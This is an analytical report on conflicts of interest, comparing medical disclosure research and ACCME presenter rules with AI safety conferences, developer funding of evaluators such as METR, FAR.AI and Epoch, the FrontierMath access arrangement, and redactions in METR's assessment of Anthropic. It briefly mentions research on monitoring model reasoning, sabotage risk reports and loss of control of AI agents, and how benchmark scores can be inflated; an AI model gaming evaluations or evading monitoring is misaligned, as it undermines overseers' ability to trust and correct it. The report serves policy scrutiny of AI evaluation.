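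According to NEJM Clinician, the doctors were good at telling strong trials from weak ones. But when a company had funded a trial, they thought it less rigorous, had less confidence in its result and were less willing to prescribe the drug. They did this whether the trial was strong or weak. An editorial in the same journal criticised the doctors for this and urged them to believe the data. The counterargument is that a reader who sees only a summary cannot check the data, and that company-funded trials favour their sponsors on average.

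NEJM's *Why I Applaud the Skeptical Physicians* (2012) points out that the doctors in the experiment knew that the trials were invented and that the researchers were interested in funding disclosures. Doctors also know they are supposed to distrust company money, so they may have given the answers they thought were expected.

Researchers hid the purpose of two later trials from participants, and neither trial found an effect of disclosure. Buffel du Vaure, Boutron and colleagues (2014), in *Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts*, gave 354 French family doctors one abstract each, drawn from 75 real company-funded trials whose conclusions all favoured the drug. Some doctors saw no mention of funding, some saw the company's name, and some also saw which authors worked for it or took its money. Tijdink, Smulders and colleagues (2019), in *The effects of industry funding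 and positive outcomes*, sent Dutch psychiatrists an abstract about an invented drug for psychosis, with or without a notice that its maker had funded the trial.

The psychiatrists agreed afterwards that a drug company can influence results, rating the statement 8 out of 10 on average. They also rated the abstract 0.81 points less credible on a ten-point scale when the new drug beat the old one. But they did not connect their general suspicion of companies with the funding notice they were shown.

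### Do peer reviewers?

The largest trial, reported by John, Loewenstein and colleagues (2019) in *Effect of revealing authors' conflicts of interests in peer review*, took place at the *Annals of Emergency Medicine*. Reviewers there do not see authors' names and normally do not see their conflicts of interest either. Over almost four years, the journal emailed the authors' disclosures to about half of its reviewers. Most manuscripts had at least one reviewer who saw the disclosures and one who did not, so the researchers could compare their opinions of the same paper.

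Here are the results next to those of the two trials with doctors. A negative number means readers who saw the tie gave a lower score.

| Trial | Score | Effect of showing the tie | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buffel du Vaure and colleagues, funding and authors' ties | Confidence, 0 to 10 | −0.4 | −1.3 to 0.4 |
| Tijdink and colleagues | Credibility, 1 to 10 | −0.12 | −0.47 to 0.28 |
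| John and colleagues, manuscripts with any declared conflict | Overall quality, 1 to 5 | 0.11 | −0.05 to 0.26 |
| John and colleagues, manuscripts with company funding | Overall quality, 1 to 5 | 0.03 | −0.24 to 0.30 |

The French trial had only enough doctors to detect a large effect, so it could not rule out a moderate one. The journal trial is much more informative. The journal's editors had said it would take a difference of about 0.4 points to change their decision on a paper. Even for the 115 manuscripts with company funding, the interval excludes a drop of that size, although John and colleagues regard this comparison as exploratory. The other declared conflicts included government and university grants, which give a reviewer little reason for suspicion.

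In a survey afterwards, 78% of the reviewers who had received the disclosures remembered them, so most had not missed the email. Reviewers said that conflicts were important and that they could correct for them. But when the researchers asked what scores they would have given with the opposite information, their answers were almost identical to the scores they had given. Of the 221 reviewers who answered a question about their written comments, 81% said the disclosure had not affected those comments at all.

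Løberg, a Norwegian researcher interviewed in Tidsskriftet (2020), was not surprised by this. People may judge quality by whether the authors did things correctly, while a tie might instead affect how far they believe the result. Løberg's criticism is fair, because nobody asked the reviewers whether they thought the findings were true. However, the reviewers did rate whether the conclusions followed from the results and whether the authors presented the results objectively, and neither rating fell when they knew about a tie.

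The trial also offers a clue about the ASCO abstracts. Among reviewers who had seen no disclosures, manuscripts with declared conflicts averaged 2.85 and the rest averaged 2.62 on this journal's scale, where higher is better. Company-funded manuscripts also averaged 2.85. These reviewers knew neither the authors' names nor their funding, so they were probably responding to something in the manuscript. That supports the quality explanation, though a polished manuscript can score well even if its conclusions are wrong, and some reviewers may have guessed the sponsor from the drug.

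ICML's program chairs can now give reviewers a similar warning. Going by the journal trial, a routine notice would probably not change scores. The chairs' notice might have more effect because they would send it only when they thought the conflict was important, whereas the journal's reviewers received disclosures for every paper, even those with nothing to declare.

### Can disclosure make the speaker worse?

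Disclosure could also change how the person disclosing behaves. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) tested this with jars of coins in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*. Relias Media's *COI disclosure not a surefire remedy* describes one experiment, in which the researchers divided 146 students into advisers and estimators. The advisers could handle each of six jars, worth between $10.01 and $27.06, for as long as they liked before advising the estimators, who knew less about the jars. Some advisers earned more if the estimator's guess was high, which gave them a reason to exaggerate.

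Estimators who learned about this incentive did not discount the advice enough, and their advisers exaggerated more than advisers whose incentive stayed secret. Cain and colleagues suggest that advisers exaggerate more because they expect listeners to discount the advice, and that they may also feel free to exaggerate once they have given fair warning. An estimator who discounts the advice only slightly can therefore end up further from the truth than one who never heard about the conflict.

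A conference speaker could react the same way. After showing a slide with the words "employee of Larkspur", an engineer might feel free to call the problem solved because the audience knows where the claim comes from.

Later experiments disagree about whether disclosure makes advisers exaggerate more. In a direct replication of a follow-up study that used house prices instead of coins, advisers again exaggerated more after disclosure. The replication found little or no effect on how the people they advised used the advice, but when the researcher pooled its data with the original study's, those people ended up with less money after disclosure. *Disclosing advisor's interests neither hurts nor helps* (Ismayilov and Potters, 2013) found that deceptive advice was equally common with and without disclosure. Advisers in that experiment did not think disclosure made deception more acceptable, which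 counts against the idea that a warning eases the adviser's conscience.

The setting probably matters. Advisers in the coin-jar experiments face no later consequences for exaggerating, while a researcher who oversells a filter may have to answer for it next year. Deck and Tracy added reputation to a similar experiment in *Keeping a Clean Reputation* and concluded that compulsory disclosure can make matters worse and may be unnecessary where advisers compete for clients. Conference speakers compete for attention and have reputations to protect. But if nobody else can test a model, a speaker's exaggerated claims about it may never be exposed.

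Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, defend the original finding of the coin-jar study, on which Cain was lead author. They argue that disclosure works well mostly in experiments that make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying on purpose. Real advisers are often biased without knowing it, so the listener has no obvious lie to reject. Cain has a stake in this argument, but it applies well to research talks, because an engineer who overrates a filter usually believes in it.

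John and colleagues mention a more hopeful possibility, that researchers who know they will have to disclose a tie may decline it, soften their recommendations or say more about the limits of their work. The fall in reported bias at SAGES in 2011, before the society had altered any talks, would fit this. Nobody seems to have tested either reaction in conference speakers. A conference could do so by telling a random half of its speakers, before they write their slides, that the chair will announce their company ties. Specialists could then compare the claims in both groups' talks with the papers.

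### Giving reviewers a task

John and colleagues think the reviewers in their study may have ignored the disclosures because the journal hadn't told them what to do with the information. A reviewer who learns that a company funded a paper could recommend rejection, check the methods again or do nothing, and there is no agreement on which is right.

In the small study by Davis and colleagues, by contrast, evaluators were specifically asked to look for bias, and they found the evidence reasonable less often when they knew about a speaker's tie. The studies differ in too many ways to compare directly, but people may use a disclosure more when it helps them answer a question they already have.

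For papers with serious conflicts, John and colleagues suggest that editors bring in an expert on methods or an extra reviewer. An AI conference could do this for a paper on a company's own filter, and give the extra reviewer specific questions, such as whether an outsider could repeat the test. Such questions are more useful than a general warning about company money, because the answers could count for or against the paper. The conference could test this approach by assigning the extra reviewer to a random half of such papers and comparing how often authors in each half had to correct a claim before publication.

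## Should a developer's employees and shareholders be allowed to present?

Since disclosure seems to have so little effect on how people judge research, an organiser might prefer to bar some speakers from presenting. ACCME requires this for owners and employees of healthcare companies. Its *Eligibility* rule treats their ties as impossible to resolve, because they have a legal duty to act in the company's best interests. An employee also has to follow the employer's instructions on how to work, whereas a consultant has more freedom. A consultant can therefore speak after a review, even if they earn more from the company than its employees do.

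ACCME's ban would not cover an AI developer. It applies to firms whose main business is healthcare products used by or on patients, and ACCME lists software developers among the organisations that can run accredited courses. An AI conference that copied the ban would have to decide which companies it covers and when it starts to apply to them. ACCME bars the founders of a biomedical start-up only once the company begins to seek regulatory approval, for instance by applying to test a drug in people. The nearest equivalent for an AI developer might be the first sale of a model, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have all been selling models for years.

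### The exceptions to ACCME's ban

Owners and employees can still take part in three situations:

- The content has nothing to do with the company's products or business.
- The content is limited to basic science or research methods, and the speaker makes no recommendations about care.
- The person is a technician who teaches the safe use of a device, without recommending whether or when to use it.

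ACCME's *Case Scenarios* (2022) applies these exceptions to 14 invented examples. A scientist whose employer is developing cancer treatments can present early results on a gene's role in tumour growth, even though the employer paid for the research. The owners of another company can present animal tests of their arthritis drug. But a company's chief medical officer cannot present the safety results of a first trial in people, so someone who isn't an employee has to present them. The owner of an implant company cannot give a talk on how regulators clear devices if it opens with the success of the owner's latest artificial hip. The part-owner of a company that makes a knee-repair device cannot moderate a session on knee surgery, even though the moderator presents no research.

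A course director who is a paid consultant to a device company and sits on its board can lead a session on when to use the device, provided the organiser mitigates and discloses the tie. This example fits badly with ACCME's reason for the ban, because board members normally have a legal duty to the company too.

### How medical societies have applied it

SAGES, the surgical society, used to let people with an ownership interest in a company present after an automatic review of their slides. It was later cited for violating ACCME's standards because owners had been among its speakers and teachers. The case depended partly on whether the owners' companies were relevant to their sessions, which a society and its accreditor can disagree about. The citation is not evidence that any owner gave a biased talk. SAGES now excludes owners as speakers and planners.

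Other societies obey the rule and still keep the research. The American College of Rheumatology applies it only to the presenter. The policy that ACR (2020) announced let company employees and private owners co-author an abstract but not present it. This is easy to enforce, but it allows a university colleague to read out slides that the company wrote.

The American Society for Laser Medicine and Surgery kept such talks on its 2019 programme but removed their continuing medical education (CME) credit. In the *Program-at-a-Glance*, the society's education director assured attendees that these "Non-CME" sessions had gone through the same quality checks as the rest. Some abstract sessions had two versions in the same room, one with credit and one without. This satisfied the accreditor, but the audience still heard the same talks, and the society had told them that the "Non-CME" label was no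 reason for concern.

In 2009, ACCME made clear that company employees could not speak about their employers' products. When Clyde Yancy, president of the American Heart Association, learned in 2010 that this would stop them from reporting research at the association's annual meeting, Yancy protested publicly, and the director of the US National Institutes of Health joined in. As MM&M reported, ACCME then agreed that employees could present if the organiser took complete control of the content. That meant peer review, with the organiser also deciding which research was relevant, how the speaker would present it and in what context.

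An oral presentation at NeurIPS would meet the first condition, but the conference doesn't control how authors present their work. In any case, ACCME's current standard doesn't list peer review among its exceptions.

Talks by company scientists, the subject of the dispute, made up about 0.5% of the abstracts at the association's recent meetings. ACCME's chief executive said that other organisers reported similar numbers, typically 20 to 30 out of 4,000 to 5,000, but added that nobody could know whether one of them contained the cure for cancer.

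### The rule that ASCO never applied

In 2013, the cancer society ASCO adopted a rule that went further by covering a study's authors as well as its speaker. Under its *Policy for Relationships with Companies*, ASCO would refuse company-sponsored research if, in the past two years, the first, last or corresponding author had worked for the sponsor, held a major shareholding in it or belonged to its speakers' bureau, a group of doctors paid to give promotional talks. An earlier ASCO rule had restricted only the principal investigators of clinical trials, with case-by-case exceptions.

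ASCO counted a talk as promotional if the company had a contractual right to dictate the content, made the slides and had final approval, or expected the speaker to act as its representative. A company could still check slides for legal compliance without making the talk promotional. Many talks by a developer's staff might meet this definition, since a company that employs the speaker can usually insist on changes.

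The society delayed enforcement until it could assess the rule's effects. Healio's *Financial conflicts common, often undisclosed among authors of ASCO practice guidelines* (2019) dates the pause to 2014 and attributes it to concerns among health professionals and drug companies. ASCO then spent two years collecting data on authors' ties. Policy & Medicine's *ASCO Removes Restrictions on Researchers’ Conflict of Interest* (2017) reports that the rule would have excluded less than 2% of the articles accepted by ASCO's journals but about 11% of the abstracts accepted for its meetings. Many of those abstracts were about early-stage new treatments or tumour biology, and most were for posters or publication only.

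ASCO dropped the restrictions in 2017 and confirms that it had never implemented them. One reason it gave was that, as a leading source of information on cancer, it felt responsible for getting important findings to its members. Another was researchers' objection that the rule would keep qualified scientists from presenting their work where others could criticise it. ASCO also thought that disclosure, peer review and managing individual conflicts would serve its goals best. The new policy "does not create a presumption of impropriety" when an author has ties to a company (quoted in Chapman, 2017, *New ASCO policy on author relationships with companies*).

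These arguments are reasonable, but they rest on how much work ASCO would lose. None of these accounts mentions a test of whether the 11% was more biased than the rest. Because only a few of the affected abstracts were for talks, the figures could also support a narrower rule that barred these authors from giving talks but kept nearly all of the research as posters. Some company employees still could not speak in ASCO's accredited sessions, so ASCO did not abandon exclusion altogether.

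The 2013 policy, ASCO's strictest, included an exemption that is especially relevant to AI. It exempted certain articles in ASCO's *Journal of Oncology Practice*, on subjects such as health informatics, because companies gather the data and their employees often write the papers.

### What would a ban remove from AI safety research?

Much of the research on AI developers' newest models requires access that normally only their staff have. Staff can inspect a model during training, compare it with versions the company never released, and study its internal workings when the company keeps them secret. Outsiders can do some of this by invitation. If a conference refused all work by employees, its audience would hear less exaggeration about these models but would also learn much less about them.

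How much a conference would lose depends on what the rule bars. If NeurIPS copied ACR and barred developers' employees only from presenting, papers with a co-author from elsewhere could still be presented. Bosten and Kleinberg found that about nine in ten language-processing papers with a company author had such a co-author. The proportion may well be lower for safety research on unreleased models, which nobody has counted.

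ASCO's rule would exclude more papers, but authors could get around it. In machine learning, as in medicine, the first author usually does most of the work and the last is often the senior researcher. A team could put a doctoral student first, make a professor the last and corresponding author, and move the company's engineer to the middle. The paper would then pass, even if the engineer had designed every test.

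Changing the presenter can also make it harder for the audience to get answers. If an engineer claims that a filter stops 95% of attacks, someone can ask how many other tests the company ran. The engineer may dodge the question, but a student who joined the project for a summer may not know the answer.

The case for a ban is strongest where slide review can't help, such as when a company chose not to publish certain tests and its employee may not be free to discuss them. A ban might also push developers to give outsiders more access, because only outsiders could present results about their models on the main stage. However, developers would still choose the outsiders and decide what to show them. They could also publish the same claims on their own websites or present them in the exhibition hall, where the claims would probably get less scrutiny.

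Excluding employees and shareholders would also stop them from presenting unfavorable findings about the developer's products. ACCME's ban applies whether the speaker praises the product or reports a fault. If an AI conference adopted the same rule, an OpenAI employee could not have presented the company's finding that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's.

A ban makes more sense for roles that many other people could fill. A conference can easily find someone without ties to a developer to chair a session comparing five companies' filters, or to choose the speakers for a panel on whether chatbots are safe for children. Keeping developers' staff out of these roles loses little evidence, and whoever fills one can affect several talks at once. For original research that only insiders can do, I would not expect the benefit of a ban to justify losing the research.

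### Is a safety evaluation basic science?

ACCME's exception for basic science would let developers' staff present some research without opening the stage to product claims. Here is how the exceptions might apply to an engineer at a developer, using the nearest medical example in each case:

| What the engineer wants to do | Nearest medical example | Could the engineer do it? |
|---|---|---|
| Explain how a small experimental model stores facts | A company scientist on a gene's role in tumour growth | Yes |
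| Describe a new method for testing filters | The exception for research methods | Yes |
| Give the same talk, opening with the success of the company's own filter | An owner on device approval, opening with the company's implant | No |
| Report safety tests of a chatbot the company is about to release | A chief medical officer on the first trial in people | Probably not |
| Chair a session that compares filters | A part-owner moderating a session on knee surgery | No |

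The chatbot is the hard case. Its tests help decide whether the public should use the model, much as the safety results of a first drug trial help decide whether to give the drug to more patients, although the tests could be called pre-clinical because the public has not used the model yet. In ACCME's example, the chief medical officer was going to present data, with no mention of advising anyone to prescribe the drug. By that standard, a developer's employee could not present a safety evaluation of a product, even if the employee did not call the product safe.

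The comparison with medicine is limited because doctors may change a patient's treatment after a talk, while most people at an AI conference are there to do more research. But some of them choose models for their employers, and journalists and officials also use the results. An organiser could ask whether someone might reasonably buy, release or regulate a product because of the talk. If so, the talk is closer to a recommendation about patient care than to basic science.

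Drawing the line there would let developers' staff speak freely about experimental models that nobody uses, but not about the models that a billion people use. That is sensible if the only aim is to avoid bias, because the company has more to gain from claims about its products, but it would also take away the inside evidence that the public most needs.

### Private and public shares

ACCME treats anyone who holds shares in a private healthcare company as an owner and bars them from presenting, unless an exception applies. Shareholders in a publicly traded company do not count as owners, and the organiser reviews their holdings like any other tie. ACCME also allows a review for people with stock options. Someone with options in a private company could therefore present after a review, but ACCME would bar them as an owner once they used the options to buy shares.

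Suppose a university professor owned 1,000 shares in Anthropic and wanted to present a test of Claude, the company's chatbot. On 18 November 2026, a conference with ACCME's rule would have had to refuse. The next day, Anthropic began trading on the Nasdaq at an offer price of $83 a share (Hürriyet Daily News, *Anthropic began trading after biggest IPO*, 2026), and the conference could have reviewed the talk and allowed it. The shares ended that day at about $97.17 (The Paypers, *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO*, 2026). The restriction would therefore have loosened on the same day that the professor's holding rose about $14,170 above its value at the offer price.

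The conference would still have to refuse a colleague with the same amount invested in OpenAI, which remains private. *OpenAI files for IPO* (Eadicicco and Duffy, 2026) reports that the company filed confidentially for a listing in June 2026 but said it might take a while. By November it was not planning to list until 2027. Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, whose shares are already publicly traded.

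The distinction makes more sense for a small medical start-up, where a few people may own most of the company and one impressive talk could help it raise money. OpenAI was private when investors valued it at $852 billion, and a single conference talk would be unlikely to change its value much. Its employees' shares could also be sold. Mint's *After Anthropic, OpenAI files for IPO that could top $1 trillion* reports that the company was planning to let staff sell shares at that valuation. ACCME's argument about legal duty doesn't justify the distinction well, because small shareholders normally owe the company no such duty, whether or not it is listed.

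The problem is clearest with former employees. A researcher who left OpenAI for a university and kept some shares would count as an owner and could not present even a very critical study of ChatGPT, while a former Anthropic researcher in the same position could now present after a review.

A stock market listing does not change how the ban applies to current staff, because it covers employees whether or not they own shares. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO Listing LIVE Updates* (2026) puts the wealth of Chris Olah, who leads Anthropic's research on how models work internally, at about $20 billion at the offer price. He and a new engineer with no shares would face the same ban.

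A review that looks only at a speaker's own shares can also miss investments between companies. Alphabet owns nearly 10% of Anthropic, and Amazon owns about 11%. A Google engineer who presented a flattering test of Anthropic's Claude would be praising a rival's product, but Google's parent, Alphabet, has a stake in that rival worth about $149 billion.

An AI conference could avoid most of these oddities by basing its rule on how much a holding is worth to the speaker, whether or not the company is listed. Speakers would then have to tell the organiser the value of their shares, which none of the main AI conferences clearly asks for in its rules.

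### When is a consultant really an employee?

The distinction between employees and consultants causes a similar problem. The imaginary professor who works for Larkspur one day a week for $60,000 a year is an employee, so ACCME's rule would bar the professor from giving a talk about Larkspur's chatbot. If a colleague earned $200,000 a year from Larkspur as an independent consultant, the organiser could review the slides and let the colleague speak.

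Chhabra and colleagues propose treating surgeons as "de facto" employees of any company that pays them more than twice the median US household income in a year. The median was $80,610 in 2023, which puts the threshold at $161,220. They mainly want the conference to label these authors as de facto employees or paid contractors in the programme and the abstract. They also suggest that authors who earn more than five times the median may already be ineligible to present at accredited events, but they do not propose a firm ban.

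The threshold would affect few people. Only about a quarter of the 165 SAGES authors with large payments had received more than $100,000 over two years from all companies combined, so at most about 43 of the 683 authors in the study could have exceeded it. *Conflict of interest in academic oncology* proposes a much stricter rule, which would keep people off the educational programme at major cancer meetings if they received more than $10,000 in a year from any one company. Payments for running a clinical trial would not count.

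Any threshold is somewhat arbitrary, and a consultant could avoid the label by stopping at $161,000. A label would still be useful, because an audience that sees only "consultant" cannot tell a $500 fee from a $500,000 one. But a threshold based on fees would miss a professor who took no money from Larkspur and relied on it for $1 million of free computing. It would also depend on consultants reporting their fees honestly.

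## What ties do outside safety researchers have to developers?

Many outside safety researchers have never worked for a developer but still depend on one for money, models or data. The amount of money is a poor guide to how much control the developer gains. It may fund a study and have no say in it, or provide only free access and still decide which evidence the public sees. To judge a tie, a reader needs to know who chose the question, who saw the results first, and whether the developer could redact, delay or block them. NeurIPS does not ask researchers to disclose any of this in their funding statements.

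### Grants and pooled funds

The simplest tie is a grant from one company to one team. Bak-Coleman and colleagues, for example, disclosed a past Meta grant in their study of social media research. With most grants, researchers propose the question and the company chooses which proposals to fund, so it has most of its influence before the work begins.

Developers can also pay into a shared fund. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, supports one called the AI Safety Fund. FAR.AI, a nonprofit that researches AI safety and runs workshops on it, is one of the fund's grantees. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) names the fund as one of five principal supporters behind the commitments FAR.AI received in 2025. It does not break down the total, so readers cannot tell how much came from developers. It also does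 not say who chose the projects or whether any funder sees results early. FAR.AI planned to use part of the combined money to develop ways of verifying developers' safety claims, so developers are helping to fund the verification of their own claims.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, has a similar pool called the Alignment Project, which developers also pay into.

Pooling companies' money weakens the link between any one company and a particular study. A grantee who finds a fault in ChatGPT has less reason to fear losing support if OpenAI's money is mixed with other companies'. But pooling doesn't reduce the influence of interests the companies share, such as avoiding strict regulation. Their influence also depends heavily on whether they or an independent panel choose the projects.

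Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes a dedicated fund for testing developers' models, because charitable donations are too small and unpredictable to support enough evaluators. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, would bring its founding members together and provide the first money. This would protect evaluators from the influence of any one developer, but not from the Forum's.

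Fellowships can make a developer's money even harder to trace. FAR.AI planned to use part of the $30 million to support more than 20 fellows a year. A developer may therefore pay part of a fellow's costs through two other organisations, and the fellow might never think to disclose it. Anthropic also runs its own fellowship, in which its staff mentor outside researchers and can influence their choice of question in a way that a distant funder cannot.

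### Free access, paid evaluation and the prospect of a job

Testing a large model thoroughly takes a lot of computing, which developers sell by the token, a unit of text a little shorter than a word. Some developers give outside researchers free tokens. Beth Barnes, founder of the nonprofit evaluator METR, wrote that several developers gave METR continuing free access for research, even when it was not evaluating a particular model.

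Researchers who get free use of a public model can choose their questions and publish the answers with fairly little restriction. When they get early access to an unreleased model, the developer has much more control, including over which details are confidential.

Other evaluators charge for their work. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists contracts with Google DeepMind and xAI for model evaluations in 2025. Epoch, a research nonprofit, aims to charge at least as much as industry consultants so that it doesn't subsidise its clients. When it chooses partners, it considers whether it will have full editorial independence over anything publishable. The page does not give the terms of each contract, so readers cannot tell whether Epoch had that independence.

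Outside researchers who write a paper with a developer's staff may have to wait for the company's approval to publish it. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, a former OpenAI employee said that policy, communications and legal staff combed through papers for unflattering implications. According to the employee, most comments from outside the research team were about appearances, and people avoided projects they did not expect to get cleared. This is one anonymous account about OpenAI's own researchers, but an outside co-author would have to wait for the same clearance.

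A researcher may also hope to work for a developer. In *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment*, Hashim lists economists and philosophers who recently left universities for Anthropic and Google DeepMind. An entry-level research economist at Anthropic earns nearly three times the median salary of American professors in those fields. Researchers who want such a job have a reason not to offend the company, but a disclosure form covering the past 36 months will not reveal this motive.

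### FrontierMath

A company that pays for a benchmark, a standard set of questions for comparing models, may get to see the questions. This happened with FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems that Epoch announced in November 2024. As Fortune (2025) reports, models such as GPT-4 had solved less than 2% of them. On 20 December, OpenAI announced that its new o3 model had scored just over 25%. Epoch updated its paper the same day to thank OpenAI for its support. Earlier versions had not mentioned the company.

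Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* sets out its terms with OpenAI, which commissioned and owned 300 problems. OpenAI could see every problem and solution except the solutions to a "holdout" set of 50 that Epoch was still finalising for independent tests. Epoch could test any company's model on the problems and publish the score, but needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else.

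OpenAI had no right to block a bad score. Its advantage over rivals was that it could run its own models on most of the problems as often as it liked. Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems. Commenters on *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, the online post that exposed the arrangement, pointed out that OpenAI could still have used the problems to compare versions of a model and choose the best, which can inflate a score without any training on the answers.

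Nobody has shown that OpenAI did this with o3. Epoch's lead mathematician believed the 25% score was legitimate, but said Epoch could not vouch for the score until it had run its own test on problems OpenAI had not seen. Besiroglu had described this holdout set as if it already existed, but the lead mathematician said Epoch was still developing it.

The more than 60 mathematicians who contributed to the benchmark signed non-disclosure agreements and were told not to email about the problems or use common online editing tools. These precautions suggested that no AI company would see the problems, and many contributors did not know that OpenAI already could. Some commenters argued that people who had written questions to help warn the world about dangerous AI had instead given OpenAI a tool for improving its models.

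Epoch gave two slightly different explanations for its silence. Besiroglu first wrote that the contract specifically prevented Epoch from disclosing who had funded the work or that OpenAI had access to the data. Epoch later said that it needed permission to name OpenAI publicly, but that the contract did not stop it from telling the contributing mathematicians that an AI company was the sponsor. Besiroglu acknowledged that Epoch had told only some of them about a company's involvement, and that it should have negotiated harder for the right to be open.

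An author whose contract forbids naming a sponsor cannot honestly complete the funding statement a conference requires without breaking the contract.

Epoch promised to tell future contributors about industry funding and data access before they took part, and to publish both. Its list of funders now includes OpenAI's original FrontierMath commission and two further FrontierMath projects from 2026. The list gives amounts for nearly all the donations but for none of the company contracts, including OpenAI's, and Epoch may leave out contracts worth less than $30,000. Epoch also discloses that it invests some of its money in AI companies' shares.

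FrontierMath measures ability, not safety, but a developer could commission a safety benchmark on the same terms. A developer that owned the list of attacks used to test its filter could adjust the filter until it stopped 95% of them, yet the filter might do much worse against attacks not on the list.

### METR's money and access

METR studies whether developers might lose control of their AI systems. It says on its website that it is funded by donations and a small contract with the European Union's AI Office, and that it has never accepted funding from AI companies. It also says it uses "significant free tokens" from them for evaluations, research and engineering, but does not state their value. Free tokens are in-kind support, so METR receives something valuable from developers even though it takes no payment from them.

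METR's earlier policy, as Barnes described it, was to accept donations from individual employees of AI companies as long as they were not senior decision-makers and such gifts made up less than half of its funding. METR now refuses any donation that employees of the leading AI companies make or direct. It can probably afford to, since METR's *Updates* records about $71 million in new commitments over the six months to August 2026.

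METR still needs the developers' cooperation. It promises them secrecy in return, and its *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of secrecy. Only the researchers directly involved know about work on an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename. This makes companies more willing to give METR access, but few people, even inside METR, can check the work as a result.

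The developer usually learns the results before the public does, and has some power over what METR publishes. For its first Frontier Risk Report, METR gave each company a private report before it published the joint one. The companies could then decide which of their non-public evidence METR could disclose, but according to Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, they had no editorial control. Here is what METR saw and what the public did not see in that project and two others, which Sato, a METR staff member, and METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* describe.

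| METR's work | Non-public material METR had | What the public did not see |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5 | An "assurance checklist" and the model's written reasoning | Details of the checklist, some longer extracts of the reasoning, and context about an interim report to OpenAI |
| Frontier Risk Report on Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI | Internal models and evidence about the risk of losing control of AI agents | Any non-public evidence that a company did not approve for release |
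| Reviews of Anthropic's risk reports in early 2026 | A supplement, and a version of one report with five extra passages | The five passages, and the supplement itself |

Sato said that none of the GPT-5 redactions affected METR's conclusions, but readers have to take METR's word for it.

### The November 2026 assessment of Anthropic

METR got much deeper access for a study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, at Anthropic's invitation, METR's staff examined data on training and computing power, scores for unreleased models, and interviews with Anthropic's researchers. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

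METR's access improved its estimate. Anthropic had already published a figure of 1.7 times in the documentation for its Haiku 5.5 model. METR calculated 1.9 times on the company's own index, and explained that its figure was higher because it included newer models that Anthropic had not released. An outsider who refused all help from Anthropic could not have made that calculation.

In return, Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. METR kept the right to publish its overall conclusions about risk, and to say whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether its findings depended on the missing material. According to METR's text, reprinted in German in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, Anthropic removed much of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR included a table of the important evidence it could and could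 not discuss, and acknowledged that the public would have to rely on its judgement far more than was ideal.

METR reported that it had seen no evidence of a major obstacle to further progress over the next 12 months, though it had little confidence in this conclusion. The blogger thezvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic had redacted the analysis of possible obstacles, so other researchers cannot tell whether METR overlooked an obstacle.

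Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), McCandlish said the details were commercially sensitive and could give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster. The second reason is serious, since faster progress elsewhere would increase the danger that METR is worried about. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's business, and outsiders can't judge how much of the missing material was dangerous to publish.

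An evaluator that sees the full text can at least judge the redactions for itself. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic supplied both redacted and unredacted drafts of the report, and METR found the redactions justified on balance.

METR criticised Anthropic despite the redactions. On the same day, it published a review of the company's August risk report and concluded that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Anthropic planned to sell shares to the public later that month. The finding of rapid progress may have appealed to investors, but it is hard to see how the company gained from the criticism.

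### Do donors' Anthropic shares compromise METR?

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that developers give outside evaluators, such as METR, the same access as employees. Two days later, the Substack writer Kevin Bass (2026) alleged on X that METR was not independent of Anthropic at all. The argument has three steps:

1. The Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz put Anthropic shares, now worth more than $7.7 billion, into a charity called the Good Ventures Foundation.
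2. That foundation's money supports METR, along with many groups that warn about the dangers of AI.
3. METR therefore cannot afford to say anything that would seriously harm Anthropic.

The first step is partly documented. Moskovitz confirmed that the shares "are entirely in our foundation", according to Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted*, which did not itself try to establish whether the allegation was true. The $7.7 billion is less certain. Forbes had estimated the donated holding at up to 0.8% of Anthropic, and investors valued the company at $965 billion in May 2026. Multiplying the two gives

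0.008 × $965 billion = $7.72 billion.

Bass's figure is therefore about the most the holding could have been worth on that estimate. The foundation's latest available tax filing shows $10.1 billion in assets but lists private investments only by general category, so Anthropic's name does not appear.

The second step has weaker support. METR's published list of supporters does not name Good Ventures or Coefficient Giving, the organisation that recommends grants for it, but the list ends with "many others", which could include them. Without giving amounts, Protos' *Amazon’s $190B Anthropic stake has links to SBF* states that METR receives money from both. The newsletter *Who Funds the Watchdogs* says that METR's predecessor received about $1.5 million from Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, in 2022, and that METR has since deliberately sought other donors. None of these records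 shows that METR gets most of its money from the foundation.

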